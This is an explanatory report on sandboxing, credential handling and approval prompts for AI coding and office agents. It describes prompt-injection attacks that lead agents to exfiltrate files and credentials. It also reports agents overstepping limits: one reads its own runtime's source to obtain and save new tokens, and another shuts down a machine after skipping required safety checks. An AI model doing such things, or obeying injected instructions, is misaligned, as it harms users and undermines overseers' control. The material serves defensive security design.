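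The phone model suits apps that mostly work on their own data, but an agent is useful because it works on data belonging to other programs. If the developer's agent had its own account and an empty folder, it couldn't do Monday's job until someone gave it access to her mail and project.

### The browser's renderer and broker

A browser also processes strangers' data with the user's rights. Google's Chrome, released in 2008, splits this work more strictly than Internet Explorer's Protected Mode did. A process called the renderer interprets web pages and runs their scripts but can't open the user's files at all. A broker outside the sandbox handles files, network connections and stored passwords. If the user uploads a photo, the broker shows the file list and gives the renderer only the photo the user picked.

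In early versions of Chrome, one renderer could hold pages from several sites, so an attacker who took it over could read the webmail open in another tab. Since 2018, desktop Chrome has put different sites in different renderers, and the broker won't give one site's renderer another site's cookies. Chrome can do this because every page has an address that identifies its site. An agent combines text from many sources in one context, so systems such as FIDES have to add labels.

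### Granting access by choosing a file

On phones and in sandboxed Mac apps, the file picker also grants access to files. When an app requests the picker, the operating system opens it in a separate process, the broker, which has access to all the user's files. When the user chooses a file, the system treats the choice as permission and gives the app access to that file alone, so the user doesn't have to answer a separate security question.

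Roesner and colleagues (2012) extended this idea in *User-Driven Access Control*, which proposed "access control gadgets", such as a camera button that an app places in its own window but the system draws and controls. Pressing the button takes the picture and gives the app permission to use the camera for it. They preferred this to permission lists at installation, which users see before they know what the app will do, and to prompts, which interrupt the task. The method works only if the press comes from the user, so the system has to stop apps from simulating a click or covering the button with a misleading picture.

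Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, uses the same approach by having the user select a workspace folder. That one choice covers every file in the folder, including any password file the user has forgotten. The agent needs this breadth because it decides which files to open as it works. If the developer had to choose each file separately, she would have to find the fault in the build herself.

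An agent that operates the mouse and keyboard also weakens the picker, because it could open the picker and choose the cloud key. To prevent this, the operating system would have to tell the agent's clicks apart from the developer's and refuse the agent's in the picker.

### How Claude Code and Codex confine commands

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can run on a developer's own computer. Each has a sandbox for the shell commands that the model requests. According to *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), running commands is one of the things Codex does most often. Codex's sandbox is meant to let it work in the user's existing setup within limits that the user controls. OpenAI explains that these limits also apply to every process that a command starts, so a build script can't escape them by launching another program.

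The operating system does the enforcing, with different mechanisms on each platform:

| Platform | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux, and Linux inside Windows (WSL2) | Bubblewrap | Bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Windows itself | No sandbox | Separate accounts, file permissions and firewall rules |

Bubblewrap starts a program with its own view of the disk, in which some folders are read-only and others may be missing. Seccomp limits which system calls a program can make. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, the strongest protection on Linux depends on kernel features that some containers turn off, and when they are off, Codex may fall back on a different mechanism, Landlock.

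Windows was harder because it had no ready equivalent of Seatbelt or Bubblewrap that fully met OpenAI's needs for a coding agent, as InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) reports. Before OpenAI built its own sandbox, Codex users on Windows had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026). In the stronger of its two modes, the new sandbox can run commands in dedicated accounts with few rights, much as Android does with apps. The weaker mode isolates the network less well and can't enforce every combination of file rules.

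Newer tools can use Microsoft Execution Containers instead. Unsloth, whose software runs and trains models, uses them on Windows and reports that they add 164 milliseconds to each tool call, compared with 110 for Seatbelt on a Mac and 50 for Bubblewrap on Linux. A hundred calls would therefore take 5 to 16 seconds longer, which hardly matters when the model itself takes minutes. Unsloth also has a "low" security mode that searches each call for dangerous patterns without using the operating system's sandbox. An attacker may be able to evade this search, as with SEAgent's argument patterns.

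The two agents also behave differently when sandboxing fails. On a Mac, Codex refuses to run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy. Claude Code's documentation from May 2026 describes a setting that makes a missing sandbox a hard failure, which Anthropic intends for organizations that require sandboxing. Without that setting, a developer may believe her commands are confined when they aren't.

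### What a command can reach by default

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to the December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. The developer has to turn it on with the command `/sandbox` or in a settings file. Codex applies its sandbox from the start. If the stranger's email persuades the agent to run shell commands on Monday, on a Mac or Linux laptop, the results are similar once both sandboxes are on:

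| The command tries to | Claude Code, sandbox on | Codex, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Save a change in the project | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete the tax returns | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read the cloud key | Allowed | Allowed |
| Post the key to a new web address | Blocked unless the user or the permission mode allows it | Blocked unless the user approves it |

Both agents can also request permission to run a blocked command outside the sandbox, so the second row holds only if neither the developer nor her settings allow an exception.

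Both sandboxes restrict writing much more than reading. Claude Code's commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but they can read most of the machine. Anthropic says the readable files include those that hold remote-login keys and Amazon cloud credentials. Commands also inherit Claude Code's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords.

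The network block therefore has to protect the key, but it stops only direct theft. The key can still leave in a project file with the next push. Anything a command prints also goes into the model's context, and so to the company that runs the model. Anthropic notes that isolation doesn't change what the agent sends to that company.

The developer can close the gap by forbidding the agent to read the key. Codex accepts exact paths and patterns such as `**/*.env`, which matches files that often hold secrets. On Linux and Windows, though, it looks for matching files before the sandbox starts and may search only to a set depth. The rule could therefore miss a secret stored deeper in the project or one that a script creates later.

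A stricter Codex profile allows reading only in the project and a minimal set of system folders. This is close to the SELinux policy for the developer's agent, except that Codex supplies the list of system folders, which she would otherwise have to work out from refused accesses.

### The network proxy

A build often has to download something, so cutting off the network entirely would stop much ordinary work. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands have no direct route to the internet, and their traffic goes through a proxy, a program on the same machine that checks each requested host against an egress allowlist. The list starts empty, and the permission mode determines what happens when a command tries to reach a host that isn't on it.

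Codex keeps network access off until the user turns it on. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the proxy, which limits commands to hosts the user has allowed, is a separate feature that was also off by default in May 2026. Turning on network access without the proxy therefore gave the agent's commands unrestricted access to the internet. When the proxy is on, a rule that denies a host always overrides one that allows it.

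The Codex proxy also blocks addresses on the laptop itself and on private networks, where a database may accept connections without a password. An attacker can try to get around this by registering a domain name and pointing it at a private address. Codex looks up each name before allowing it. OpenAI says this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the address can change between the check and the connection.

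Codex can search the web without giving its commands network access. By default, its search tool uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching pages live. This makes it harder for an attacker to prepare a page for a particular victim, but the index can still contain malicious pages.

A proxy of this kind checks where traffic is going and not what it contains, so data can still leave through an allowed domain.

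### Tools that run outside

Besides running shell commands, the developer's agent can read and edit files and fetch web pages with Claude Code's built-in tools, which run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. If the developer adds the cloud key to the sandbox's list of forbidden reads, `cat` can't open it, but the list doesn't apply to the built-in Read tool. Likewise, the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the built-in web fetch tool. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance that a control on one path to a file doesn't automatically cover the other, so she needs a rule in both the sandbox settings and the tool permissions.

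MCP servers are programs that connect an agent to other services through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Claude Code's local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. If the developer's agent reads mail through one, the sandbox can't stop it from also deleting mail. Codex profiles don't cover MCP servers, connected apps or tools that operate a browser either.

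A model can't open a file or a connection itself, so the agent's runtime does this for it, as Chrome's broker does for a renderer. Chrome's broker allows only a limited set of operations, but a coding agent's runtime may let the model read any file the user can read.

Users can also add exceptions. Claude Code has a list of commands that run unsandboxed, and OpenAI recommends rules for particular commands instead of widening the whole Codex sandbox. A narrow exception is usually better than a broad one, but exempting a command such as `python` would let any program the agent writes run unsandboxed.

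A sandbox can also confine more of the agent than the commands it runs. Anthropic offers its sandbox software separately, so a developer can run all of Claude Code inside it or confine a single MCP server. Bolin gives an example of confining an MCP server with the Codex sandbox. When all of Claude Code runs inside the sandbox, it needs network access to Anthropic's model and sign-in servers, but its built-in tools come under the same limits as its commands.

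### Container, local sandbox or virtual machine

Anthropic uses three designs, for users with different needs and skills:

| | Server container | Local sandbox | Local virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork |
| Where code runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's system | A separate Linux system on the user's computer |
| Files that code can change | Temporary files | Mainly the project | Mainly a folder the user selects |
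| User must understand shell commands | No | Yes | No |
| Startup cost | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a whole system |

The server container is the safest for the user because the code never runs on her computer. The container runs under gVisor, software that handles a program's system calls so that the program doesn't call the host's kernel directly. Its files disappear when the session ends. But the container can't access the developer's project.

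An agent in the local sandbox can work on the project directly, and Anthropic expects the sandbox's users to judge the exceptions. It considers this reasonable for developers, who can read a shell command and know what deleting a folder does. Cowork's users do general office work, and many couldn't tell whether a long `find` command was safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary for them that didn't depend on anyone's approval.

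Cowork's virtual machine has its own kernel and disk. It can access the selected folder and a folder of Claude's settings, but nothing else on the host computer, and the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Users can make a folder read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. Under the last option, an agent that misread a request couldn't delete the files, though it might still overwrite them with something useless. A link inside the folder can point to a file elsewhere, so Cowork has to find where the link leads before it checks the path.

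In the first version, the agent's loop also ran inside the virtual machine. No process outside could grant a command an exception, so an injection could not obtain one by persuasion. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside. It says this had minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still controls which files and hosts the agent's code can reach.

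Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, and updates to the virtual machine could break them. Some also had to communicate with programs on the host, such as a database. This change weakened security more than the other one, because those servers now run like any other software the user has installed, and an administrator has to decide which ones to allow.

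Another drawback of the virtual machine for companies was that its isolation hid Claude's activity from the security software that monitors their employees' computers. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

Other designers have also kept the agent outside the sandbox. Simon Willison, who proposed the dual-LLM pattern, has released three prototype sandboxes that receive commands from an agent running normally on the user's computer. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) argues that this prevents the agent from modifying itself or its immediate surroundings and makes the boundary easier to audit. The drawback is that the agent's own tools are also outside the sandbox. In Willison's simplest demonstration, the user starts an agent called Pi with its built-in tools switched off, so it has to work through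 the sandbox.

Developers can choose from other separate sandboxes. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), a Kudelski Security post dated November 23, compared four of them: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell.

For the developer's build, the local sandbox is probably enough if she also blocks reads outside the project. A virtual machine makes more sense for code she doesn't trust at all, or for an agent that will run unattended for hours.

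### Keeping the policy out of the agent's reach

A sandbox that the developer can turn off with one command is not mandatory in Loscocco and colleagues' sense. This may be acceptable when she is the only user and wrote the policy. It becomes dangerous if the agent, or a stranger whose files the agent opens, can change the settings.

Claude Code had a flaw of this kind. A project's settings file can define a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments. If the developer started Claude Code in a stranger's project that she had downloaded to review, it read the project's settings before asking whether she trusted the folder, so the stranger's command ran before she answered. Three vulnerabilities reported to Anthropic between mid-2025 and January 2026 relied on code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. The fix was to wait to read a project's settings until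 the user accepts the folder. The command sandbox wouldn't have helped, because hooks run outside it.

A hijacked agent could also change the settings for its next session. Codex keeps its own settings folder read-only even when the rest of the project is writable, and it protects the folder where Git, the version-control program, stores its data. Git can run scripts from that folder, so an agent that could write there could plant a command that later runs in the developer's own shell. Git also saves each commit there, so the agent needs an exception before it can commit changes. To prevent similar tampering, Anthropic tells users who install its sandbox software separately to put it outside every folder that the agent may write to.

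Companies can also take the decision away from users. A requirements file published by OpenAI permits only the read-only and workspace-writing modes, which rules out running Codex without a sandbox. Claude Code administrators can forbid access to a path, and users can't undo the rule. However, the Vermont guidance points out that the Claude Code process enforces this rule itself, so the rule depends on that process working correctly and isn't backed by a check in the kernel.

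Even a policy that the agent can't edit depends on the software enforcing it. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes how capable agents broke out of real isolation layers in 2026, so nobody can assume that Anderson's first requirement, a tamperproof monitor, holds. Cowork's design accounts for part of this risk, since two of its six isolation mechanisms work outside the virtual machine's kernel and would remain in place if the agent gained full control inside the virtual machine.

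## Credentials, remote services and the confused deputy

A sandbox limits what the developer's agent can do on her laptop. But when the agent pushes Monday's fix, the change happens on the code-hosting site's computers, under the site's access rules. The kernel's label `agent_t` stays on the laptop, and so does any label that a system such as FIDES put on the text behind the request. The site receives only a token, a long random string that it issued to the developer. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which the site accepts from anyone who sends them.

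The stranger could steal the token and use it from another computer, or persuade the agent to use it on the stranger's behalf. Network rules on the laptop can make theft harder, but they do little to prevent persuasion, because the agent has to contact the hosting site to do its job. Persuading the agent to misuse the token is an example of the confused deputy problem, which predates AI agents by decades.

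### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), about an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about which language features people used, and stored them in `(SYSX)STAT`. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let the compiler write to any file in SYSX.

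The billing records were in the same directory, in `(SYSX)BILL`. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs to the compiler, whose code had been correct until Tymshare added the license. It could have refused names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused names in SYSX, but that directory's name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have had legitimate access to it. Refusing `(SYSX)BILL` alone would have meant changing the compiler each time someone added another sensitive file.

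The underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to indicate which one it was using. Let *A*ᵤ be the files that the customer may write and *A*ₕ the files that the license covers. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to a file *n* whenever

*n* ∈ *A*ᵤ ∪ *A*ₕ.

But debugging output should have gone only to files in *A*ᵤ, and the license was meant only for the statistics.

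Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by choosing one of its two authorities before opening a file. A request for the billing file under the customer's authority would now fail. But some applications needed more than two hats, and the system had permissions besides those for files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

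### The same fault in an agent

Suppose the developer's token lets her write to all of her company's repositories on the hosting site, including the one for its billing software. She gives the token to the agent for Monday's fix. In the email, the stranger says that the billing repository also needs a change and supplies the code. If the agent pushes it, the site checks the token, finds that the developer may write to that repository, and accepts the change. Her token corresponds to the home files license, and the repository's name to `(SYSX)BILL`.

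Hardy's compiler was easier to repair than the agent because separate parts of its code wrote statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could specify the right authority for each. A model has no such separate parts, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Databases once had a similar weakness, which let attackers type commands into web forms. Programmers fixed it with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the data. A language model doesn't separate the two, so David C expects that developers can reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection but may never eliminate it.

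The post recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party keeps only that party's privileges. The rule applies Biba's low-water mark to people and has the same drawback, since the agent couldn't push the repair after reading the stranger's email.

### Capabilities

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. Tymshare's compiler received the name of the output file and the permission to write to it through separate mechanisms. In a capability system, the compiler would write to the statistics file with a capability supplied by the company, and to the debugging output file with one supplied by the customer. A customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for them to pass on, and so could not make the compiler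 write to them by typing the file's name.

The developer could give her agent a capability to push to the branch `build-fix` of one repository. The stranger's email could still mention the billing repository, but the agent would have no rights there. An ordinary token instead carries rights to many resources, and each request names one of them separately from the token, as at Tymshare.

Capabilities also make sharing easier. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops identity standards, gives the example of Bob, who is allowed to read one of Alice's files and wants Carol to read it too. Under an access list, Bob has to ask Alice to add Carol. If Alice is away, he will more likely give Carol his password. A developer who gives an agent her personal token takes the same shortcut. With a capability, Bob could give Carol the right to read only that file.

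*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that capabilities can be revoked, contrary to a common objection. The owner can hand out a reference to an intermediary that forwards requests, then switch the intermediary off to end access. The paper also rejects the claims that capability systems can't confine a program and that they are formally equivalent to access lists.

But a capability doesn't ensure that its holder uses it well. If the agent can read the mailbox and push to a public repository, it can copy private mail into the repository. The compiler's programmers decided in advance which capability each kind of output would use, whereas an agent's model chooses while running, and its input can lead it to choose wrongly.

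*DelegateGuard* (2026) examines this limit for agents that pass work to other agents. The user's grant specifies a purpose, data labels, operations, destinations and how far the agents may delegate it. Each agent can narrow the grant it passes on but can't add to it. The paper shows that this prevents agents from increasing their authority or sending data to an unauthorized destination. It also proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent a leak to an authorized destination that outsiders can see. Such a monitor makes the same decision whether the agent pushes a clean repair or one with the cloud key in a comment. *DelegateGuard* therefore recommends combining capabilities with checks on content.

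### Files sent to someone else's account

An egress allowlist can have a similar fault. Anthropic's Cowork has to contact `api.anthropic.com` to use the model, so that domain was on its allowlist. An outside party reported a case to Anthropic in which a file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace with the attacker's key. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination.

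Hiding the user's credentials would have made no difference, because the attacker supplied the credential. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a capability grant, since it gives the agent every function it can reach through that domain. In this case, one of those functions was uploading files to anyone's account.

Anthropic's fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that passes requests to the company's servers only if they carry the session token issued to that machine. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The check had to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The developer's allowlist has the same weakness if it includes the code-hosting site, since the stranger could put a token in the email and ask the agent to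 push her source code to the stranger's repository.

### The prompt an employee pasted

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The prompt came with what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and the instruction to take the credentials appeared among routine setup steps. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

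The instruction came from the agent's user, an employee who had been deceived, so the agent wasn't confused about whom it was serving. Willison and Bista's rule wouldn't have helped, since the text arrived with the employee's own privileges. Blocking the outside address or keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't read them would have stopped the theft.

Someone later shared the working prompt in the company's Slack. A colleague pointed out that this created another risk, because some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a distinctive string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

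### Hiding the credential

The simplest remedy is to block the agent from reading credential files, or to store the credentials elsewhere. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes keeping Codex's sign-in tokens in the operating system's keyring, a protected store for secrets, and restricting sign-in to the company's own workspace.

A rule against reading the file that holds a developer's access token would stop an agent from printing the token. But if `git` can still get the token from the keyring, a hijacked agent can run `git push` with all of the developer's rights. It can also look for credentials that nobody thought to hide.

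Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, twice ended up with credentials it wasn't meant to hold, with no attacker involved. Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, two engineers at Microsoft, described the incidents in August 2026 in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*. In one, the agent found a credential in a customer's repository, repeated it in its report, and stored a copy in memory with a reminder not to use it. In the other, during an early test, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent read the source code of its own runtime, worked out how the runtime signed in, and asked a researcher to complete a new login. It then saved the new tokens to disk for later use.

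### Adding the credential outside the sandbox

After incidents like these, Microsoft adopted the rule that the sandbox can use credentials but can't possess them. The agent's tools run in a small virtual machine, and a separate Microsoft service manages the tokens. A push now works like this:

1. `git` asks for a credential in its usual way and receives an opaque handle, a string that is useless by itself.
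2. `git` sends its request, with the handle, through a proxy outside the virtual machine.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call, that the destination and operation match the ones approved for it, and that nothing has used it before.
4. The proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential and forwards the request.

The handle resembles Hardy's capability because it ties one right to one repository. Standard tools such as `git` need no changes. A simpler proxy might add the developer's token to every request to the hosting site. The agent then couldn't steal the token but could still use it on the billing repository.

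Even with Microsoft's handles, a hijacked agent can push sabotaged code to the approved branch. It can also obtain secrets if a permitted command returns a password or connection string in its output. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes recognizable secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it.

### Short-lived tokens for one task

A proxy protects the developer only if the agent's requests have to go through it. If she limits the token itself, the remote service enforces the limit, even when the proxy fails or someone steals the token. Cowork's virtual machine, for example, gets a token for the current session with fewer rights than the user has, and Anthropic can revoke it without revoking the user's own token.

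A thief can still use such a token until it expires. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a security analysis of multi-agent systems, lists this among its main threats. An agent hijacked by the stranger's email already has the token, so it can immediately do whatever the token allows. If the token covers one branch, the agent can add bad code only to that branch.

The limits must still apply when one agent passes work to another. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a finance agent without mentioning that its own permission was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. It can identify the caller, but it can't detect that the user authorized only a summary.

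Macaroons, a kind of token that Google researchers and colleagues introduced in 2014, can prevent this loss. The service starts with a secret key *k* and computes a signature with HMAC, a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse:

*t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier).

Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction *c*, such as "read only" or "until 5 p.m.", by computing

*t*ᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(*t*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ₊₁),

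and passing on only the new signature and the list of restrictions. The next holder can add more restrictions but can't remove one, because that would require the earlier signature. The service recomputes the chain from *k* and checks every restriction. In the invoice example, the first agent would add "read only" before handing over the token, and the payment would fail. If the user's own grant already contained that restriction, the agent couldn't forget it.

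### An account for the agent

An agent with its own account doesn't need to use the developer's. The hosting site can limit that account to one repository, record the agent's actions under its own name and close the account without locking out the developer. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, every such agent gets an identity on creation. At the Reader level, the identity can only view resources, and the agent requests temporary extra rights to change anything. At the Privileged level, it can also make approved changes without using a person's rights.

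A hijacked agent can still do everything its own account permits. If a whole team shares the agent, a separate account can even recreate Hardy's problem. A junior employee who may not restart a server could ask the agent, which may. Microsoft's rule is that the agent can never widen the caller's authority. If *A*(*c*) is what the caller may do and *A*(*a*) is what the agent may do, the session gets at most

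*A*(*c*) ∩ *A*(*a*).

Microsoft applies the caller's role before the model starts, so the role determines which tools, credentials and memory are available. Without the restriction on memory, a junior employee could teach the agent a habit that it would later follow in an administrator's session.

This rule depends on who started the session, whereas Willison and Bista's depends on whose text the agent has read. Under this rule, if an administrator asks the agent to read a log that a stranger can write to, the session keeps the administrator's rights.

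Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, and suggests the answer may be a mixture. The developer's company would probably want the hosting site to record her name for the request and the agent's for the push.

### Checking each operation at the service

Many agent frameworks control which tools a model can call but don't check what it does with them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) gives the example of a support agent with a tool called `issue_refund`. If the runtime accepts any well-formed amount and destination from the model, the model's output determines who gets a refund. The paper argues for a check on each call that considers its exact values, the person it is for, and the current session.

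This check is strongest at the service itself, because every route to the operation ends there. Microsoft found that its agent could perform a blocked action through another channel that bypassed the check. According to Microsoft, a setting in the access rules for Amazon's cloud service separates requests that come through Amazon's MCP server from direct ones. A company could use this setting to refuse deletions through that server while employees can still delete things directly. The rule wouldn't help if a hijacked agent had credentials to call the service directly.

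A hijacked agent can still request anything that passes the checks, such as the payment to supplier 2210, an approved supplier that was owed money. An agent that nobody has hijacked can do the same. Microsoft had told its agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because a shutdown had been safe in a similar situation before. It had the authority to shut the machine down, so it would have passed an identity check.

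Microsoft now requires human approval for every change and blocks deletions. It is also building a separate component to score each proposed action by its operation, target and supporting evidence, so that low-risk actions can proceed without approval.

### Agents that keep running

These protections matter more for persistent agents, which hold credentials for days and often work unattended. According to OpenClaw's documentation, most such software keeps the agent's loop, the credentials and the shell in one process. Running that process in a virtual machine protects the host computer but leaves the credentials in the same process as the shell. OpenClaw can instead keep the credentials in a trusted gateway and run commands elsewhere, but it leaves sandboxing off by default. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents adopted the same separation in 2026, according to the OpenClaw documentation.

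OpenAI combines several of the remedies above for its staff's persistent agents. OpenAI's *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* lists trusted control services, the Codex sandbox, automatic review of actions, agent identity and monitoring. OpenAI takes a similar approach with its consumer agents, called dots. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each dot has its own computer and works in the apps the user connects, with a separate check before it acts.

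The separate computer keeps a hijacked dot away from the files on the user's laptop. It doesn't protect a mailbox the user has connected, because the mail provider accepts the dot's requests. The mailbox's protection depends on the check before each action and on how much access the connection grants.

### Services with only coarse permissions

The developer can't always narrow the connection. Most services that let users connect an app rely on OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password. The limits are called scopes, and each service decides which ones to offer. Gmail's read-only scope, for example, covers every message in the mailbox. She can't use it to give her agent only the weekend's mail about the build, however precise the policy on her laptop is.

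A proxy can impose finer limits than the service does, as Microsoft's handles do. But someone has to program the proxy to interpret each request and update it when the service changes. A custom proxy may also be less reliable than standard components. In Anthropic's file-upload case, the virtual machines and other standard components worked, but the allowlist proxy that Anthropic had built itself failed.

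Standards for finer permissions already exist. A 2020 extension to OAuth lets a token identify both the user and the party acting for her. A 2023 extension lets an app request permission for something as specific as one payment of a stated amount to a stated account. Neither helps unless the service supports it. The November 2025 version of MCP's authorization rules also builds on OAuth, so it can't make a service's scopes any finer.

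There is less agreement on how to identify agents. In May 2026 Anthropic called for common identity standards and pointed to a project on the subject at NIST, the US standards institute. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST post from August, Fisher (2026) argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. *Delegation Without Trust*, from September, still lists as a requirement that cryptographic proof link every agent's authority to a grant from a human.

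Until more services offer narrow permissions, the developer can get some of the same effect by separating the resources. She can give the agent its own account on the hosting site, with access to one repository, and its own mailbox, to which she forwards only messages about the build.

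## Approval prompts and human attention

Even if the developer gives her agent its own account and mailbox, some job will eventually need an action that her policy forbids, such as installing a compiler or pushing to a second repository. Designers of strict policies usually add a prompt that pauses the agent and asks the user to allow the action. SEAgent, Progent and Codex can all fall back on such a prompt, and the strictness of the policy then depends on how strict the user is when answering.

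### What an approval grants

Prompts differ in what triggers them and in how much a single click allows:

| Prompt | Trigger | What the user sees | What approval grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows User Account Control (UAC) | A program asks for administrator rights | The program's name and publisher | Those rights, until the program closes |
| Android before 2015 | The user installs an app | A list of the permissions the app wants | All of them, while the app stays installed |
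| Android since 2015 | A running app asks for a sensitive permission | The permission, sometimes with a reason | That permission, usually until the user withdraws it |
| Claude Code, manual mode | The agent wants to run a command that no rule allows | The command | That command, or every later one that matches a saved rule |

An agent's request is harder to judge than an app's. When a developer approves `python build.py`, she approves whatever the agent has put in that file. If she saves a rule that always allows `python`, she also approves every Python program the agent writes later.

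### What happened on Windows and Android

People struggled even with the simpler prompts. In a 2010 study that included interviews, Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov found that most participants neither understood UAC's prompts nor considered them carefully. By then, Windows 7 had reduced the number of prompts by letting many of Windows' own programs gain administrator rights without asking, but malware authors learned to get the same rights through those programs. Administrator Protection requires a face scan, fingerprint or PIN, which makes reflexive approval less likely but doesn't help the user decide whether to approve.

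Android's early prompts let users either accept every listed permission or not install the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed, and 42% of laboratory participants didn't know that the permissions existed.

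About 20% of the laboratory group noticed permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect other users by warning them in app reviews. That wouldn't work for an agent, because its request to run a particular command may appear only once, on one person's screen.

Asking later, when an app uses a permission, gives the user more context. But Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues showed in *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) that it could also produce more prompts than a user could answer. They gave 36 people modified phones for a week and logged 27 million requests for protected resources. Apps requested the 12 most sensitive permissions 213 times an hour per user. About 75% of all requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, usually with the screen off.

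Asking only once doesn't solve the problem either. A user may let a map app read her location while she is looking at it, without expecting it to do so all night. When the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had made a sensitive request, 30 of the 36 wanted to block at least one request, and together they wanted to block 35% of the requests, usually because the request had nothing to do with the app's purpose.

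Android 6 switched to prompts at the time of use. Android 10 added an option to share location only while using the app, and Android 11 added one-time permission for location, camera and microphone. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 people on their own phones for 30 days. Participants refused 16.7% of requests, about the same as in a smaller US study three years earlier. They refused 26.9% of unexpected requests and 12.2% of expected ones. On Android 10, two thirds of the location permissions they granted applied only while they were using the app.

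People therefore used the choices that the new prompts gave them, though refusal rates can't show whether they chose well. Users refused 7.1% of requests with an explanation and 15.4% of those without one, yet Cao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that many apps' explanations were wrong. This is worrying for agents because an agent's explanation comes from the model, so if a stranger's email has hijacked the model, the explanation may serve the stranger too.

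### How people answer coding agents

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. According to Anthropic, approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, appeared within weeks, and users approved about 93% of prompts. Adding a sandbox reduced prompts by 84%. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more often, so they seemed to be watching for trouble instead of checking each step.

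By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. This shows that users read plans, but it doesn't measure their caution, since they may reject a plan because they want a different design.

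A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts. Still, the drop during a session is consistent with fatigue.

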